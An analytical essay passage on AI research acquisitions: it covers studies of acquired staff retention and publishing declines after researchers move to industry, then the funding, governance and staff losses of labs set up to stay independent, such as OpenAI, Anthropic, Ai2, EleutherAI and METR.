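Turner concludes that society should stop relying on well-meaning executives and demand binding contracts, independent auditors and eventually laws. Some of his former colleagues are seeking union recognition instead. On 12 November 2026 two unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, which settles disputes over union recognition in Britain, to order a ballot at DeepMind after talks with the company broke down, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). About 1,000 staff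 would qualify. Google says it has acted in good faith and listened to employees on both sides.

The organisers told Steinhorn, for *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026), that they want the right to refuse work on ethical grounds, particularly on technology that lets armies automate killing. Steinhorn says the union would represent 1,200 employees. If the organisers win the vote, an organisation that Google neither chose nor pays will have a legal right to bargain with it over DeepMind for the first time since the sale. But the law requires an employer to negotiate with a newly recognised union only over pay, hours and holidays, so Google could accept the result and still decline to discuss weapons.

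## Whether bought researchers stay and keep publishing

A buyer that pays several million dollars per researcher expects the researchers to stay, and many founders who sell expect to keep publishing. Economists have tested both expectations using the records of hundreds of thousands of workers. Few of their studies isolate AI research start-ups, so the results describe much larger groups that these start-ups only partly resemble.

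### How many leave

The most detailed figures on whether acquired workers stay come from Kim (2020), in *Organizational Mismatch*, who used quarterly US Census Bureau records of who worked for which firm and at what pay. He identified 3,700 high-tech companies less than ten years old that other firms bought between 1990 and 2011. Because people often leave new jobs anyway, he compared 230,000 acquired workers with 1.6 million people whom the same buyers had hired in the ordinary way in the same year. The ordinary hires had all held a job before and were similar to the acquired workers in pay, age and gender.

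He counted someone as gone in a calendar year if the buyer paid them nothing that year. The figures in the column for acquired workers are the rate for ordinary hires plus his estimated gap between the two groups.

| Calendar years after the deal | Ordinary hires gone | Acquired workers gone | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.8% | 32.5% | 21.7 points |
| 2 | 35.0% | 48.6% | 13.6 points |
| 3 | 51.7% | 60.7% | 9.0 points |

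The extra departures nearly all come early. Of the acquired workers who stayed through the first year, about 42% had left by the third, against 46% of the ordinary hires. So a buyer that keeps a team through the first year can expect its members to be about as likely to stay as its other hires. Kim thinks this is because people find out quickly whether they suit a new employer.

Departures at these rates raise the price per researcher who stays. The invented start-up described earlier sold for $60 million with twenty researchers, or $3 million each. If they left at these rates, about eight would remain in the third year, and the buyer would have paid roughly $7.6 million for each one, less any retention pay that the others gave up.

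One weakness of the comparison is that the records do not separate resignations from dismissals, so buyers may have sacked some of the people who left. Kim left out the tenth or so of acquired workers who spent less than two quarters with the buyer, which removes the most obvious redundancies. He also found that acquired workers who left were about as likely to end up unemployed as ordinary hires who left. The gap in departure rates between the two groups was the same whether or not the start-up had patents, which counts against the idea that buyers keep the technology and dismiss its inventors. Still, some departures are surely forced. *The Labor Market Consequences of Acquisitions*, which covers Swedish takeovers of all kinds, reports lasting losses of earnings, partly because people lost their jobs.

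The records also lack job titles, so an engineer's match might be a salesman on the same pay. Ng and Stuart (2022), in *Acquired employees versus hired employees*, avoided this problem by using more than 30 million résumés, which list titles and degrees. They covered every purchase of a venture-backed company over two decades. In an interview for Analysis Group's *Does Acquihiring Lead to Better Outcomes in the Technology Sector?*, Toby Stuart described the method as finding each acquired employee a "twin". For an acquired developer with twelve years' experience and a degree from a top-ten computer science department, the twin was a similar developer whom the same buyer had hired in the ordinary way at about the same time.

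Acquired employees again left at a much higher rate, and the gap was wider for senior staff and people with advanced degrees. Departures were highest in executive, technical, sales and business development jobs. This is bad news for anyone buying a research team, which consists largely of technical people with doctorates. Résumé data can miss departures because some people don't update their résumés, but the Census records don't have this problem and also show that acquired employees left at a higher rate.

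The Census results on highly paid staff are less alarming than Kim makes them sound when he describes an exodus most pronounced among the top quarter of earners. Acquired high earners were still 2.0 points less likely than their colleagues to have left by the second year. Among ordinary hires, the difference was 4.6 points, so high pay kept acquired staff less well than it kept other staff.

Ouimet and Zarutskie reach a more positive conclusion in *Acquiring Labor*. They argue that some firms buy others to enlarge their workforce, and they treat the number of employees at the purchased company as a sign of this motive. Companies with more employees did better after a takeover, in both jobs and pay rises. The link with jobs was strongest where workers were scarce and in industries that rely on skilled staff. These findings don't contradict the other two studies, because Ouimet and Zarutskie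 compared acquired companies with one another rather than with ordinary hires. Their measure is also poorly suited to acqui-hires, since it would rank DNNresearch, which had three employees, among the companies least likely to have been bought for their people.

### Why acquired staff leave

The usual explanation is that acquired employees never chose their new employer. Founders and a few large investors decide on a sale, and other staff may learn of it when the public does, as most of PayPal's did according to a memoir that Kim cites. Someone who joined a start-up to avoid large companies can then end up working for one. A former start-up employee told Kim that it took months to learn the buyer's rules and jargon, and that at a big company "the priority is minimizing mistakes".

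To test this, he scored a firm as more entrepreneurial if a large share of the people who quit it joined young companies. He counted acquired workers as mismatched if their start-up scored higher than its buyer, and ordinary hires as mismatched if their previous employer scored higher than their new one. In the first year, the gap between acquired workers and ordinary hires was 25 points for the mismatched and 17 points for the rest. By the third year it was 12 points for the mismatched and only about 4 for the rest, too small to distinguish from chance. Among ordinary hires, a mismatch made almost no difference, as one would expect if they had known what they were joining.

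A mismatch raised the share of acquired staff who had left by the third year by four to six points, but each start-up the buyer had purchased before took off about one point, so roughly four to six earlier deals cancelled the effect. With experience, buyers got better at keeping people but no better at avoiding mismatched companies. The published version of the study, *Startup Acquisitions as a Hiring Strategy*, adds that the gap was smaller for staff who had been at the start-up longer, for teams whose founders stayed, and for start-ups that the buyer kept as separate units. DeepMind's founders secured this separation by insisting on staying in London, which probably benefited Google too.

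Retention pay is the other common explanation. With vesting spread over three or four years, departures should be low at first and rise when the money runs out. The Census figures show the opposite, with the largest gap in the first year. But they cover only three years, so they would miss a wave of departures in the fourth. They also come mostly from ordinary staff, since Kim left out founders and the earliest employees, and he could not see anyone's contract. The extra departures among high earners do fit the theory, because they began only in the second year. Kim connects this with the common rule that the first portion of an employee's shares vests after twelve months. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, a business school magazine, he doubted that generous stock options are enough to keep acquired staff.

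Stuart also suggests that employees who owned shares may leave because the sale made them rich enough to do so. That is plausible for a founder, but less so for most of the workers in the Census study, who received much smaller sums. An earlier draft of Kim's *Hiring through Startup Acquisitions* found that acquired workers who left were more likely to start companies of their own, some of them rivals of the buyer. A buyer may also have had little use for the team in the first place. In the model in Benkert, Letina and Liu's *Startup Acquisitions* (2023), acquired employees' jobs can become less secure when a firm buys a team mainly to keep it from a rival.

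### Fewer papers after the move

Two working papers from March 2026 measure what happens to researchers' publishing when they leave universities for companies. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) links published papers to Census employment records for 42,000 AI researchers in the United States. It compares researchers who moved to industry between 2004 and 2018 with those who moved from one academic job to another in the same period. Because everyone in the comparison changed jobs, it removes much of the distortion that arises because any move interrupts research and because people who are willing to move differ from those who are not.

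The method is called difference-in-differences. It takes the change in one group's output and sets it against the change in the other's over the same period. For papers, three years after the move, the estimate was

(after ÷ before, for movers to industry) ÷ (after ÷ before, for academic movers) = e^−1.04 ≈ 0.35

so researchers who went to industry wrote about 65% fewer papers a year than they would have if their output had changed as the academics' did. A person who would have written four papers wrote 1.4. The same calculation for patents gives e^1.84, or about 6.3, which is an increase of 530%.

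When researchers moved to industry, their chance of publishing anything in a given year fell by 30 points, a third of its earlier level, which implies a drop from about nine in ten to about six in ten. Most therefore still published something, but those who did wrote only about half as many papers as before. Their chance of obtaining a patent rose by 6 points, a large increase from a base of about 4%, but nine in ten still had none in a given year, so patents can have replaced only a small part of the missing papers. The rest of the work presumably went into products or stayed inside the company.

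Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, found similar results using different records. They matched people who had published at 89 computer science conferences with online career profiles, which gave them a sample of 150,000 people worldwide. They compared researchers who moved to Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft or IBM with others who moved to tenure-track university posts, which can become permanent. Five years later, the researchers at the firms were publishing about 57% less than the comparison group's trend would have predicted. Their papers were down 46% at AI conferences and 65% in the rest of computer science.

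The main doubt about such figures is that firms may hire researchers at the top of a good run, in which case some of the later fall is only a return to normal. People who went to the six firms had been publishing more than the future academics before they moved, and their output had been climbing faster. Miserocchi and colleagues found direct evidence that firms recruit on recent success. The International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading AI conference, publishes referees' scores for rejected papers as well as accepted ones, so the researchers could compare first-time authors whose papers had similar scores but different outcomes. An acceptance raised an author's chance of working at one of the six firms by about 3 percentage points after one year and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the next two. For students and postdocs, the effect reached 9.4 points by the third year.

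The bias could also run the other way, because people whose output was rising might have seen it rise further at a university. Akcigit's group found little sign that its two sets of movers were on different paths before they moved, and it still measured a fall of about the same size. I think the fall is real, but the exact percentage is rough.

I have less confidence in the estimate that about 1,050 AI papers a year, and 1,978 in other areas of computer science, go unwritten because researchers choose the large firms. It assumes that each researcher would otherwise have held a tenure-track post. Universities have a limited number of these posts, and when one candidate turns one down, another usually takes it and writes papers.

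Both studies cover only people who moved by 2018, when large firms published quite freely. DeepMind later tightened its publication rules, so the fall in publishing is probably larger for someone who moves now than in these studies.

### Topics and citations

Miserocchi and colleagues found that the number of papers fell in every branch of AI, most in core AI and computer vision and least in language processing. They suggest that large firms had the computers and data that language research needed, so people who joined them could do work that no university could match, and that the firms published much of it at the time. The drop in language processing may no longer be the smallest, since language models are now the firms' main AI products and the firms have most reason to keep that research private.

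Outside AI, the steepest falls were in databases, security, robotics and the study of how people use computers. The loss in security and robotics affects more than the academic record because researchers in those fields check whether other people's systems are safe. Someone who works for a system's maker is in a poor position to publish its faults.

Studies differ on whether the remaining papers are better. Five years after the move, people at the six firms were 10 percentage points less likely to have written anything that another paper cited. But they became more likely to write AI papers that ranked in the most-cited tenth, and less likely to write such papers in other areas. The top-tenth measure counts only researchers with at least one citation, so it leaves out those who had stopped publishing. Miserocchi's group plans to check how many of the extra citations come from colleagues at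 the same firm.

Earlier studies are less encouraging. Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues measured the flow of AI researchers from universities to companies in *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021), and Miserocchi's group cites them for the finding that citations rise only temporarily after a move. A later article by Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (2025), uses a large open database of publications and concludes that researchers' work tends to become less novel and less influential after they move to companies.

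The findings may conflict partly because the studies covered different groups of researchers. The 2025 article covers companies in general, while the six firms had more computing power than almost any other employer. If compute helps produce widely cited work, people who joined a smaller company would gain less from the move. The researchers who moved may also have already written their best papers. According to Schneier on Security's *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”*, a model built on nearly seven million papers showed that highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry the following year than ten-year veterans with average citations. People chosen for an exceptional early record will tend to look less exceptional afterwards, wherever they work.

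### Industry's share of AI research

Companies employ a growing majority of AI researchers but write a minority of the papers. Akcigit and colleagues found that industry's share of AI researchers in the United States rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019, while its share of AI papers rose only from 27% to 32% over roughly the same period. By these shares, the average academic wrote about two and a half times as many papers as the average industry researcher at the start of the period and about four and a half times as many at the end. The count of industry researchers includes anyone who has written mainly AI papers, even people who now manage products and do no research, so the ratio exaggerates the difference between working scientists.

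Pay helps explain why researchers move. The best-paid 1% of AI researchers in industry earned $595,000 in 2001 and $1.94 million in 2021, adjusted for inflation. The best-paid 1% in universities earned $301,000 in 2001 and $392,000 in 2021.

Industry has a larger presence at AI conferences, where more than 45% of papers have at least one author from industry, according to Miserocchi and colleagues. The two figures are compatible because a paper by one Google employee and four professors counts towards the 45%, and company researchers most want to appear at the leading conferences.

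Another possible explanation for the shortage of papers is that large firms sometimes keep top AI researchers idle to deny them to rivals. Shaolong Wu and Zefan Qian argue this in a working paper discussed in the International Center for Law & Economics' *Gotta Catch 'Em All*. Publication counts cannot show whether this is happening, because researchers working on secret projects also publish nothing.

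### Applying the results to research start-ups

The companies in the Census study were larger than DNNresearch or MetaMind, with a median of 42 employees, and only 7% of them sold scientific research and development. The study's deals also ended in 2011, a year before the Lake Tahoe auction of DNNresearch. The theory that staff leave because nobody consulted them about the sale cannot apply to DNNresearch, where all three employees were founders, but it might well apply to Element AI, which had 500 employees.

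The known cases of AI research start-up founders do not clearly break the pattern. All five founders of Whetlab had left Twitter within about five years, while most of the seven founders of Dark Blue Labs and Vision Factory were still at DeepMind after that long. So between a third and two thirds of the twelve stayed for five years, compared with the 39% of acquired workers in the Census study who were still there in the third year. Twelve people are far too few for a firm conclusion, and Google had more to offer a scientist than Twitter did.

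The publishing results apply less well to bought researchers, because they measure the move from a university to a company. Researchers at a start-up have usually made that move already, so neither of the 2026 papers would count the start-up's sale to a large firm as a move to industry. Hinton and his students moved to industry through the sale itself, since their company existed only to be sold, but most of DeepMind's staff had done so before the company was sold in 2014.

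The effect of a sale on publishing has to be measured against what the start-up would have published on its own, which is easy to overestimate. A company without revenue has to turn to products or close when its money runs out, and papers are an obvious thing to cut. MetaMind's researchers published more at Salesforce than they had before, and DeepMind's best-known work came after Google began funding it. A 65% drop in publishing is therefore a poor forecast for a group that a rich buyer keeps together as a lab. It may be a fair forecast for a group whose members the buyer spreads across its product teams, since they end up in much the same position as a professor the firm hired directly.

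A proper study would follow all of a start-up's published researchers after its sale and compare them with those at similar start-ups that raised more money instead. The data exist, because papers list their authors' names and employers. Finding the comparison group would be hard, because a start-up that can raise money easily differs from one that has to sell.

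## Labs founded to stay independent, 2015 to 2026

Some AI labs started with rules meant to prevent a sale like DeepMind's. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, Anthropic gave a group of outsiders the right to choose most of its directors, and several research institutes have no shares for anyone to buy. No large company has bought any of the best-known of these labs, but large companies have hired many of their staff, which rules against a sale do not prevent.

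### A lab that Google would not own

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that nobody could stop the development of AI and that someone other than Google should develop it first. Google had owned DeepMind for sixteen months. Altman proposed a nonprofit that would hold the technology for the world and pay its staff like a start-up if the work succeeded. He thought he could recruit many of the top fifty people. A year earlier, Yoshua Bengio had counted about fifty deep-learning experts in the world. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the email from court records.

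A nonprofit has no shareholders, so a buyer cannot pay the owners and take over, as Google did with DeepMind. Its directors can sell its assets, but the proceeds must stay in charity, and the state's attorney general can go to court if the price is too low.

As a further safeguard, Altman planned bylaws that would require the board's consent before the lab released any technology that might endanger humanity. Musk doubted the structure and suggested an ordinary company with a nonprofit beside it, according to emails that OpenAI (2024) published. In 2015 Musk also attended the only meeting of DeepMind's safety board. OpenAI opened as a nonprofit that December, and ten years later it had roughly the structure Musk had suggested.

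### The quarrel over money and control

OpenAI, then a nonprofit, soon needed more computers than its donors were paying for. Ilya Sutskever, who ran its research, explained why in an email of June 2017. A large cluster had once let a lab run many experiments at once but not make any single experiment much bigger, so a university group could still compete with Google. Researchers had since learned to spread one experiment over hundreds of processors. Sutskever estimated that the smallest cluster a lab needed to compete was now ten to a hundred times larger than before.

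A month later he asked to go from 600 graphics processors to 5,000, which would cost up to $12 million to buy and $5–6 million to run for a year. Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its first years, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman* (2026), so this request alone would have used almost half of his contributions. Sutskever estimated that Google Brain had around 100,000 processors. He had also heard that Brain's experiments reduced the computing quotas of DeepMind's researchers, which suggests that being part of Google did not always guarantee compute either. He thought hardware for AGI would ultimately cost less than $10 billion.

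That summer Musk and the other founders agreed that only a for-profit company could raise such sums, but they disagreed about who would run it. Musk wanted to own more than half of the shares, control the board at first, and be chief executive. In September Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, wrote to him that his terms could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They also rejected his view that their greatest power was their ability to leave, arguing that a company close to AGI would matter more than anyone in it.

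Musk replied that he would stop paying until they made a firm commitment to stay. Otherwise, he said, he was a fool giving them free funding to create a start-up. His fear was reasonable, because investors whose staff leave can at least hope that the new employer will buy them out, but a donor owns no shares to sell.

Reid Hoffman, the LinkedIn co-founder who later also offered money to DeepMind's founders, covered salaries in the meantime. Musk then proposed folding OpenAI into Tesla, his car company. Emails that OpenAI published show that in early February 2018 he forwarded a suggestion that OpenAI "attach to Tesla as its cash cow" and called the idea exactly right. He left that month. OpenAI chose which emails to release during a lawsuit, but Fox Business' *Federal jury delivers verdict on Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* gives the same reason for his departure.

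Tesla had already gained a researcher from OpenAI without a merger. Early in 2017 Musk asked the lab to send a team to help fix Tesla's driving software. The team included Andrej Karpathy, whom Musk then recruited to Tesla full-time, according to OpenAI. A bylaw could not have stopped Karpathy from leaving.

### What OpenAI gave up

In March 2019 OpenAI set up a company under the nonprofit's control and limited what its investors could earn. The earliest investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and the nonprofit would get everything above the limits. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July and more than $13 billion in all. According to The Decoder, it claimed about 49% of the profits. It also became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and got a licence to use its models.

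Sutskever was one of the directors who dismissed Altman in November 2023 and then had to take him back because the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft. The episode suggests that Musk was right in 2017 about the power of being able to leave. Microsoft already had a licence to OpenAI's models, so it could have ended up with the people as well without buying any shares.

OpenAI replaced this structure in October 2025 and removed the limits on profits. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the company became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that has to pursue a stated public mission as well as profit. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation holds 26% of the shares, worth about $130 billion at the time of the change, and Microsoft holds roughly 27%. Staff and other investors hold the remaining 47%.

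Whether the charity gained from this depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. Let V be its eventual value and C the total that investors and staff could have claimed under the old limits. The nonprofit would have received V − C, and it now receives 0.26V. The old rules were better for it whenever

V − C > 0.26V, or V > 1.35C

The OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake, worth $130 billion, implies a value of $500 billion for the whole company. At that value, the nonprofit would have had more under the old rules if the capped claims came to less than $370 billion, but OpenAI has not published their total. This comparison leaves out a warrant that gives the Foundation more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over fifteen years. It also ignores that some investors had made their money conditional on the change.

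In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of about $852 billion, according to Daiwa Institute of Research (2026). That is twelve times what Sutskever had expected the hardware for AGI to cost. If all the money bought new shares and the Foundation bought none, the Foundation's stake would have fallen from 26% to about 22%. OpenAI can keep selling shares without the Foundation losing formal control, because special voting rights let the Foundation appoint every director of the company and replace them at any time. But under the 2025 plan seven of the Foundation's eight directors also sat on the company's board, so they would mostly be overseeing themselves. The exception was Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee. OpenAI promised that a second director would leave the company's board within a year.

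Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft gave up its exclusive cloud rights but kept access to OpenAI's technology until 2032, including any models that an independent panel confirms as AGI.

OpenAI's protection against a sale has held so far. In February 2025 a group led by Musk offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's controlling interest, and the board rejected the offer within days. Musk was also suing OpenAI for abandoning its original purpose. One question was whether his early correspondence with the founders had created a charitable trust, which would have bound them to that purpose (Fortune, 2026). The jury did not decide this question because it found in May 2026 that Musk had sued too late. The judge adopted its advisory verdict and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Donors to other labs therefore still do not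 know whether they could enforce a similar founding promise.

OpenAI released papers and code freely in its early years as a nonprofit, but it now publishes much less. Its 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, design and training method, citing competition and safety. The company has lost senior people throughout its history. One group left to found Anthropic, Sutskever left in 2024 to start his own company, and Meta hired several OpenAI researchers in 2025.

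### Anthropic and its investors

Dario Amodei, who had led research at OpenAI, founded Anthropic in 2021 with his sister Daniela and several colleagues. They set it up as a public benefit corporation, which lets directors weigh the public purpose against profit but doesn't prevent a sale, since ordinary shareholders own the company.

Anthropic's main protection is its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which it described publicly in September 2023. The trust has five seats for trustees who own no part of the company. They hold a special class of share that lets them elect directors, at first one and in stages a majority of the board. Anthropic is incorporated in Delaware, where a merger needs the board's approval, so directors chosen by the trustees could refuse one. This is close to the golden share that DeepMind's founders could have asked Google for in 2014, but Anthropic's founders did not have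 to persuade a buyer to accept it.

Anthropic disclosed that a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trustees' powers without the trustees' consent, but it did not say how large the majority had to be. The company wanted a way out in case the experiment with the trust failed. If the biggest shareholders all wanted a sale, the trust might only delay them.

Amazon had put $8 billion into Anthropic by the end of 2024, and Google more than $3 billion by early 2025. Court papers showed that Google owned 14% of the company, could not own more than 15%, and had no voting rights or board seat. In November 2025 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion and the chip maker Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft, six times Microsoft's maximum investment.

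An investor that also sells compute can easily accept having no vote, because it earns money as its customer grows, whether or not the shares do well. It also has power over the company beyond what the charter gives it, since it could charge more for compute or supply less of it. Anthropic has reduced this risk by training its models on chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia, while OpenAI relied on Microsoft alone for most of its history. Anthropic's cloud investors also compete with each other, and none of them would want another to own the company.

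There is some evidence that Anthropic's independence is real. In November 2023 OpenAI's board reportedly asked Amodei about merging the two labs, and he declined. In early 2026 Anthropic also refused the Pentagon's terms, which Google accepted. Amazon and Google both sell to the American armed forces, but neither had the votes to overrule Anthropic.

Anthropic publishes a good deal of safety research but little about how it trains its commercial models. It has been better than its rivals at keeping people. The venture firm SignalFire estimated in 2025 that OpenAI's engineers were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as Anthropic's were to leave for OpenAI. Anthropic's fast-rising share price may explain much of this, because it gives staff a strong reason to stay that no nonprofit can offer.

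### The Allen Institute for AI

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen started the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit, in Seattle in 2014. It has about 200 staff and is best known for the Olmo series of language models. Most companies that release a model publish only its weights, the numbers that make it run, but Ai2 also releases the training data, the code and the testing tools, so outsiders can repeat the whole process.

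ProPublica's *The Allen Institute For Artificial Intelligence*, which summarises the institute's tax filings, lists spending of $97 million in 2022, $111 million in 2023 and $145 million in 2024. Donations and grants made up 99% of the institute's revenue in 2024. It ended that year with net assets of $81 million, less than seven months' spending, so it relies on its funders every year.

Ai2's main funder was Allen, then his estate, and is now the Fund for Science and Technology, a $3.1 billion foundation created on his instructions. People who spoke to GeekWire said the foundation is moving from one annual sum for the whole institute to grants for particular proposals, and that it prefers applied work to building general models. The change is understandable given the size of Ai2's budget. If the foundation spent 5% of its assets a year, a common rate for foundations, it would spend $155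 million, and Ai2's 2024 budget would take nearly all of that.

On 12 March 2026 Ai2 announced that Ali Farhadi, its chief executive, would leave. He had run the institute since 2023 and wanted to work on the largest models. Bill Hilf, the board's chair, told GeekWire that such work was "really hard" inside a nonprofit and that the board had to ask whether it was the best use of philanthropic money.

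Within two weeks Microsoft had hired Farhadi, the chief operating officer Sophie Lebrecht, and two research leaders, Hanna Hajishirzi and Ranjay Krishna. GeekWire later counted at least ten people who had made the same move, including the core of the Olmo team. They joined the Superintelligence team under Mustafa Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder who had pushed hardest for outside oversight of DeepMind. By August Farhadi was leading the team and described its long-term mission as self-sufficiency for Microsoft, according to Foley's *Microsoft 2.5* (2026).

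An Ai2 spokesperson described "a small number of departures". The ten people who left were only 5% of the staff, but they knew the most about building the institute's main product.

Money explains part of this, though Ai2 did not pay badly. Its senior research directors earned between $750,000 and $1 million in 2024, roughly twice what the best-paid university AI researchers earned in 2021 and half what the best-paid industry researchers earned that year. Farhadi received $2.08 million. American law also charges nonprofits a 21% tax on a top earner's pay above $1 million, which would come to roughly $226,000 for Farhadi.

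Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo and also left in 2026, puts more weight on the lack of support for public work. In Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2* he writes that many researchers who once wanted to be professors now feel they have to follow the money into industry. He doesn't blame them, and says he came close to doing the same. He gives the example of Karpathy, who joined Anthropic in 2026, nine years after Tesla hired him from OpenAI.

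People inside the institute disagree about how far it had fallen behind. Peter Clark, the interim chief executive, told Ai2 (2026) that projects like Olmo showed a lab could be open and still work at the frontier. Lambert says that Olmo's performance was obviously far from the frontier, and thinks its value lay in giving thousands of students and researchers a model they could take apart. Lambert is probably right on both points, and if so the institute could fall behind in building the biggest models and still keep most of its usefulness.

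The researchers who went to Microsoft may find less room for research there. John Langford's group of about fifty at Microsoft Research moved into Suleyman's organisation in September 2026. He writes in *The End of AI Frontiers* (2026) that the organisation's leaders believe in scaling and "aggressively not research". He had just lost his group, so he isn't neutral.

Ai2 has carried on. The US National Science Foundation and Nvidia are giving it $152 million over five years to build open models for science. That is about $30 million a year, a fifth of its 2024 spending. GeekWire pointed out that this funding widened Ai2's support beyond Allen's money. In October 2026 Ai2 released new software for training large models, and *Nature* published one of its papers. At the end of November it published Olmicro, five small language models with checkpoints saved throughout training so that others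 can study how the models' abilities develop. Google is giving it about $5 million and $1.8 million in cloud credits for an open climate model, according to *Ai2 gets $5M from Google* (Bishop, 2026).

The foundation still has influence over Ai2. Its chair, Paul Allen's sister Jody Allen, sits on the institute's board. Although the institute could not be bought, a funder could still change its direction by changing what it paid for.

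### EleutherAI, Mila and the Vector Institute

EleutherAI began in 2020 as a group of volunteers on a chat server who wanted to reproduce GPT-3, a language model OpenAI had not released. Google and the cloud company CoreWeave lent them computers. The group released a large training dataset called the Pile and several models for free. In 2023 EleutherAI became a nonprofit institute with about twenty full-time researchers and money from technology companies such as Stability AI and Hugging Face. That year it released Pythia, a matched set of models that researchers could compare throughout training. Ai2 credits Pythia as the forerunner of OLMo.

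EleutherAI has steadily lost people. Connor Leahy, one of its founders, left to start a company, and others went to the large labs. It has coped because volunteers can join without an employer's permission, and new ones can replace those who leave. EleutherAI cannot afford to train the largest models, so its influence has come mainly from datasets and tools.

In 2017 Canada's federal government set aside C$125 million for a national AI strategy built on three institutes: Mila in Montreal, the Vector Institute in Toronto and Amii in Edmonton. Ontario added C$50 million for Vector, and companies promised it roughly C$80 million more. Bengio led Mila, and Hinton became Vector's chief scientific adviser while still working part-time at Google.

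Most of the researchers at Mila and Vector are professors employed by a university, and the institute adds money, computers and colleagues. Companies have often hired these professors. Raquel Urtasun, a co-founder of Vector, went to run Uber's self-driving research in Toronto in 2017, and Sanja Fidler, another co-founder, opened a lab for Nvidia a year later. Both kept their university posts, as Farhadi and his colleagues did when they moved to Microsoft. The institutes keep some contact with the people they lose, and new students arrive every September.

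Researchers sometimes move from companies to independent labs. Hugo Larochelle, who ran Google's AI lab in Montreal for years, became Mila's scientific director in 2025. Bengio had stepped down from that post to start LawZero, a nonprofit that works on safe AI with about $30 million from donors.

### Safety and evaluation groups

Independent groups that study the risks of AI rely mostly on donations. The largest donor for years has been Coefficient Giving, known until late 2025 as Open Philanthropy, which spends the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind, is another donor. Moskovitz and Tallinn also invested in Anthropic, so some of the groups that examine AI companies depend on donors whose wealth rises with the value of one of those companies.

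METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, measures how long a task AI systems can complete on their own. It received about $17 million in 2024 through the Audacious Project, which gathers money from several philanthropists. It does not accept payment from AI companies for evaluating their models, although it has used free access and computing credits from them. It also depends on these companies for access, because it cannot test an unreleased model unless the maker agrees.

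The research group Epoch AI ran into trouble over funding from a lab. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, Epoch's test of advanced mathematics, and could see most of the problems. Epoch's contributors learned of this only around the end of 2024, when OpenAI was already reporting its score on the test. Epoch admitted that it should have been more open. A few months later, three of its staff left to start Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work with AI.

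Other groups and funders have lost leaders too. Paul Christiano left the Alignment Research Center, which he had founded, for a government post in 2024. Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky joined Anthropic in early 2025. Government bodies can also hire from companies. Britain's AI Security Institute, which began in 2023 with £100 million of public money, recruited Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind as its chief scientist.

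Larger security firms have bought several start-ups that sold businesses tests for security flaws in AI systems. Cisco bought Robust Intelligence in 2024, and Check Point bought Lakera in 2025. AI labs have made similar deals. In August 2025 Anthropic hired the founders and most of the team of Humanloop, a London company whose software helped firms evaluate language models, but did not buy the software. In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would buy Promptfoo, which makes a widely used testing tool. Customers who relied on Promptfoo for an outside opinion of OpenAI's models now have to get one elsewhere. None of the nonprofits could have sold its testing business this way without answering to a state attorney general or a charity regulator.

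### Why a nonprofit's staff cost nothing extra

Farhadi has twice left for a large technology company. In 2020 Apple paid an estimated $200 million for Xnor.ai, which he had helped to spin out of Ai2. In 2026 Microsoft hired him and at least nine colleagues from Ai2 itself, and GeekWire's reports mention no payment to the institute. At the $10 million per scientist that Google first offered for DeepMind, the institute would have received $100 million for ten people.

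The usual reasons for buying a start-up instead of hiring its staff hardly applied to Ai2. It had no venture investors for Microsoft to keep on good terms with, and a foundation is unlikely to have another company to sell. Ai2 also publishes its code, data and weights for anyone to use, so Microsoft did not need a licence.

Openness also helps Ai2 when staff leave. People who leave a secretive lab take much of its knowledge with them, but Ai2 had published the complete recipe for Olmo, so its remaining staff still had it. That probably helped the institute to keep releasing training software within months of losing its model builders, though a published recipe cannot replace the judgement of people who have trained several large models.

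A long commitment from its funder would be a more practical way for a nonprofit to keep its staff than higher pay or restrictive contracts, because researchers would not have to worry each year about whether their project will survive. DeepMind's founders asked Alphabet for ten years of funding for the same reason. Higher pay would help a little, but Ai2 could not have matched a company that spends billions on compute and also offers shares. A contract that barred staff from joining rivals would put off the kind of researcher who chooses a nonprofit.

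| Organisation | Who pays | Who could agree to a sale | What it publishes | Where its people go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Investors, customers | The Foundation's board, under the eye of two state attorneys general | Selected research, some model weights | Anthropic, Meta, their own companies |
| Anthropic | Investors that also sell it compute, customers | Directors, most of whom the trust may choose, and shareholders | Safety research, little on training | Few leave |
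| Ai2 | Allen's foundation, US government, Nvidia | Its board, for assets only | Models, data and code | Microsoft |
| EleutherAI | Technology companies, donors | Its board, for assets only | Models, data and code | Large labs, start-ups |
| Mila, Vector | Governments, company sponsors | Their boards, for assets only | Papers, as universities do | Company labs, often part-time |
| METR | Philanthropists | Its board, for assets only | Its evaluations and methods | Other safety groups, government, labs |

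OpenAI and Anthropic need more computing power than the other labs in the table because they compete to train the largest models. Both sold investors large stakes in their future profits to pay for it. The nonprofits that kept their original form either gave up on training such models or never planned to.

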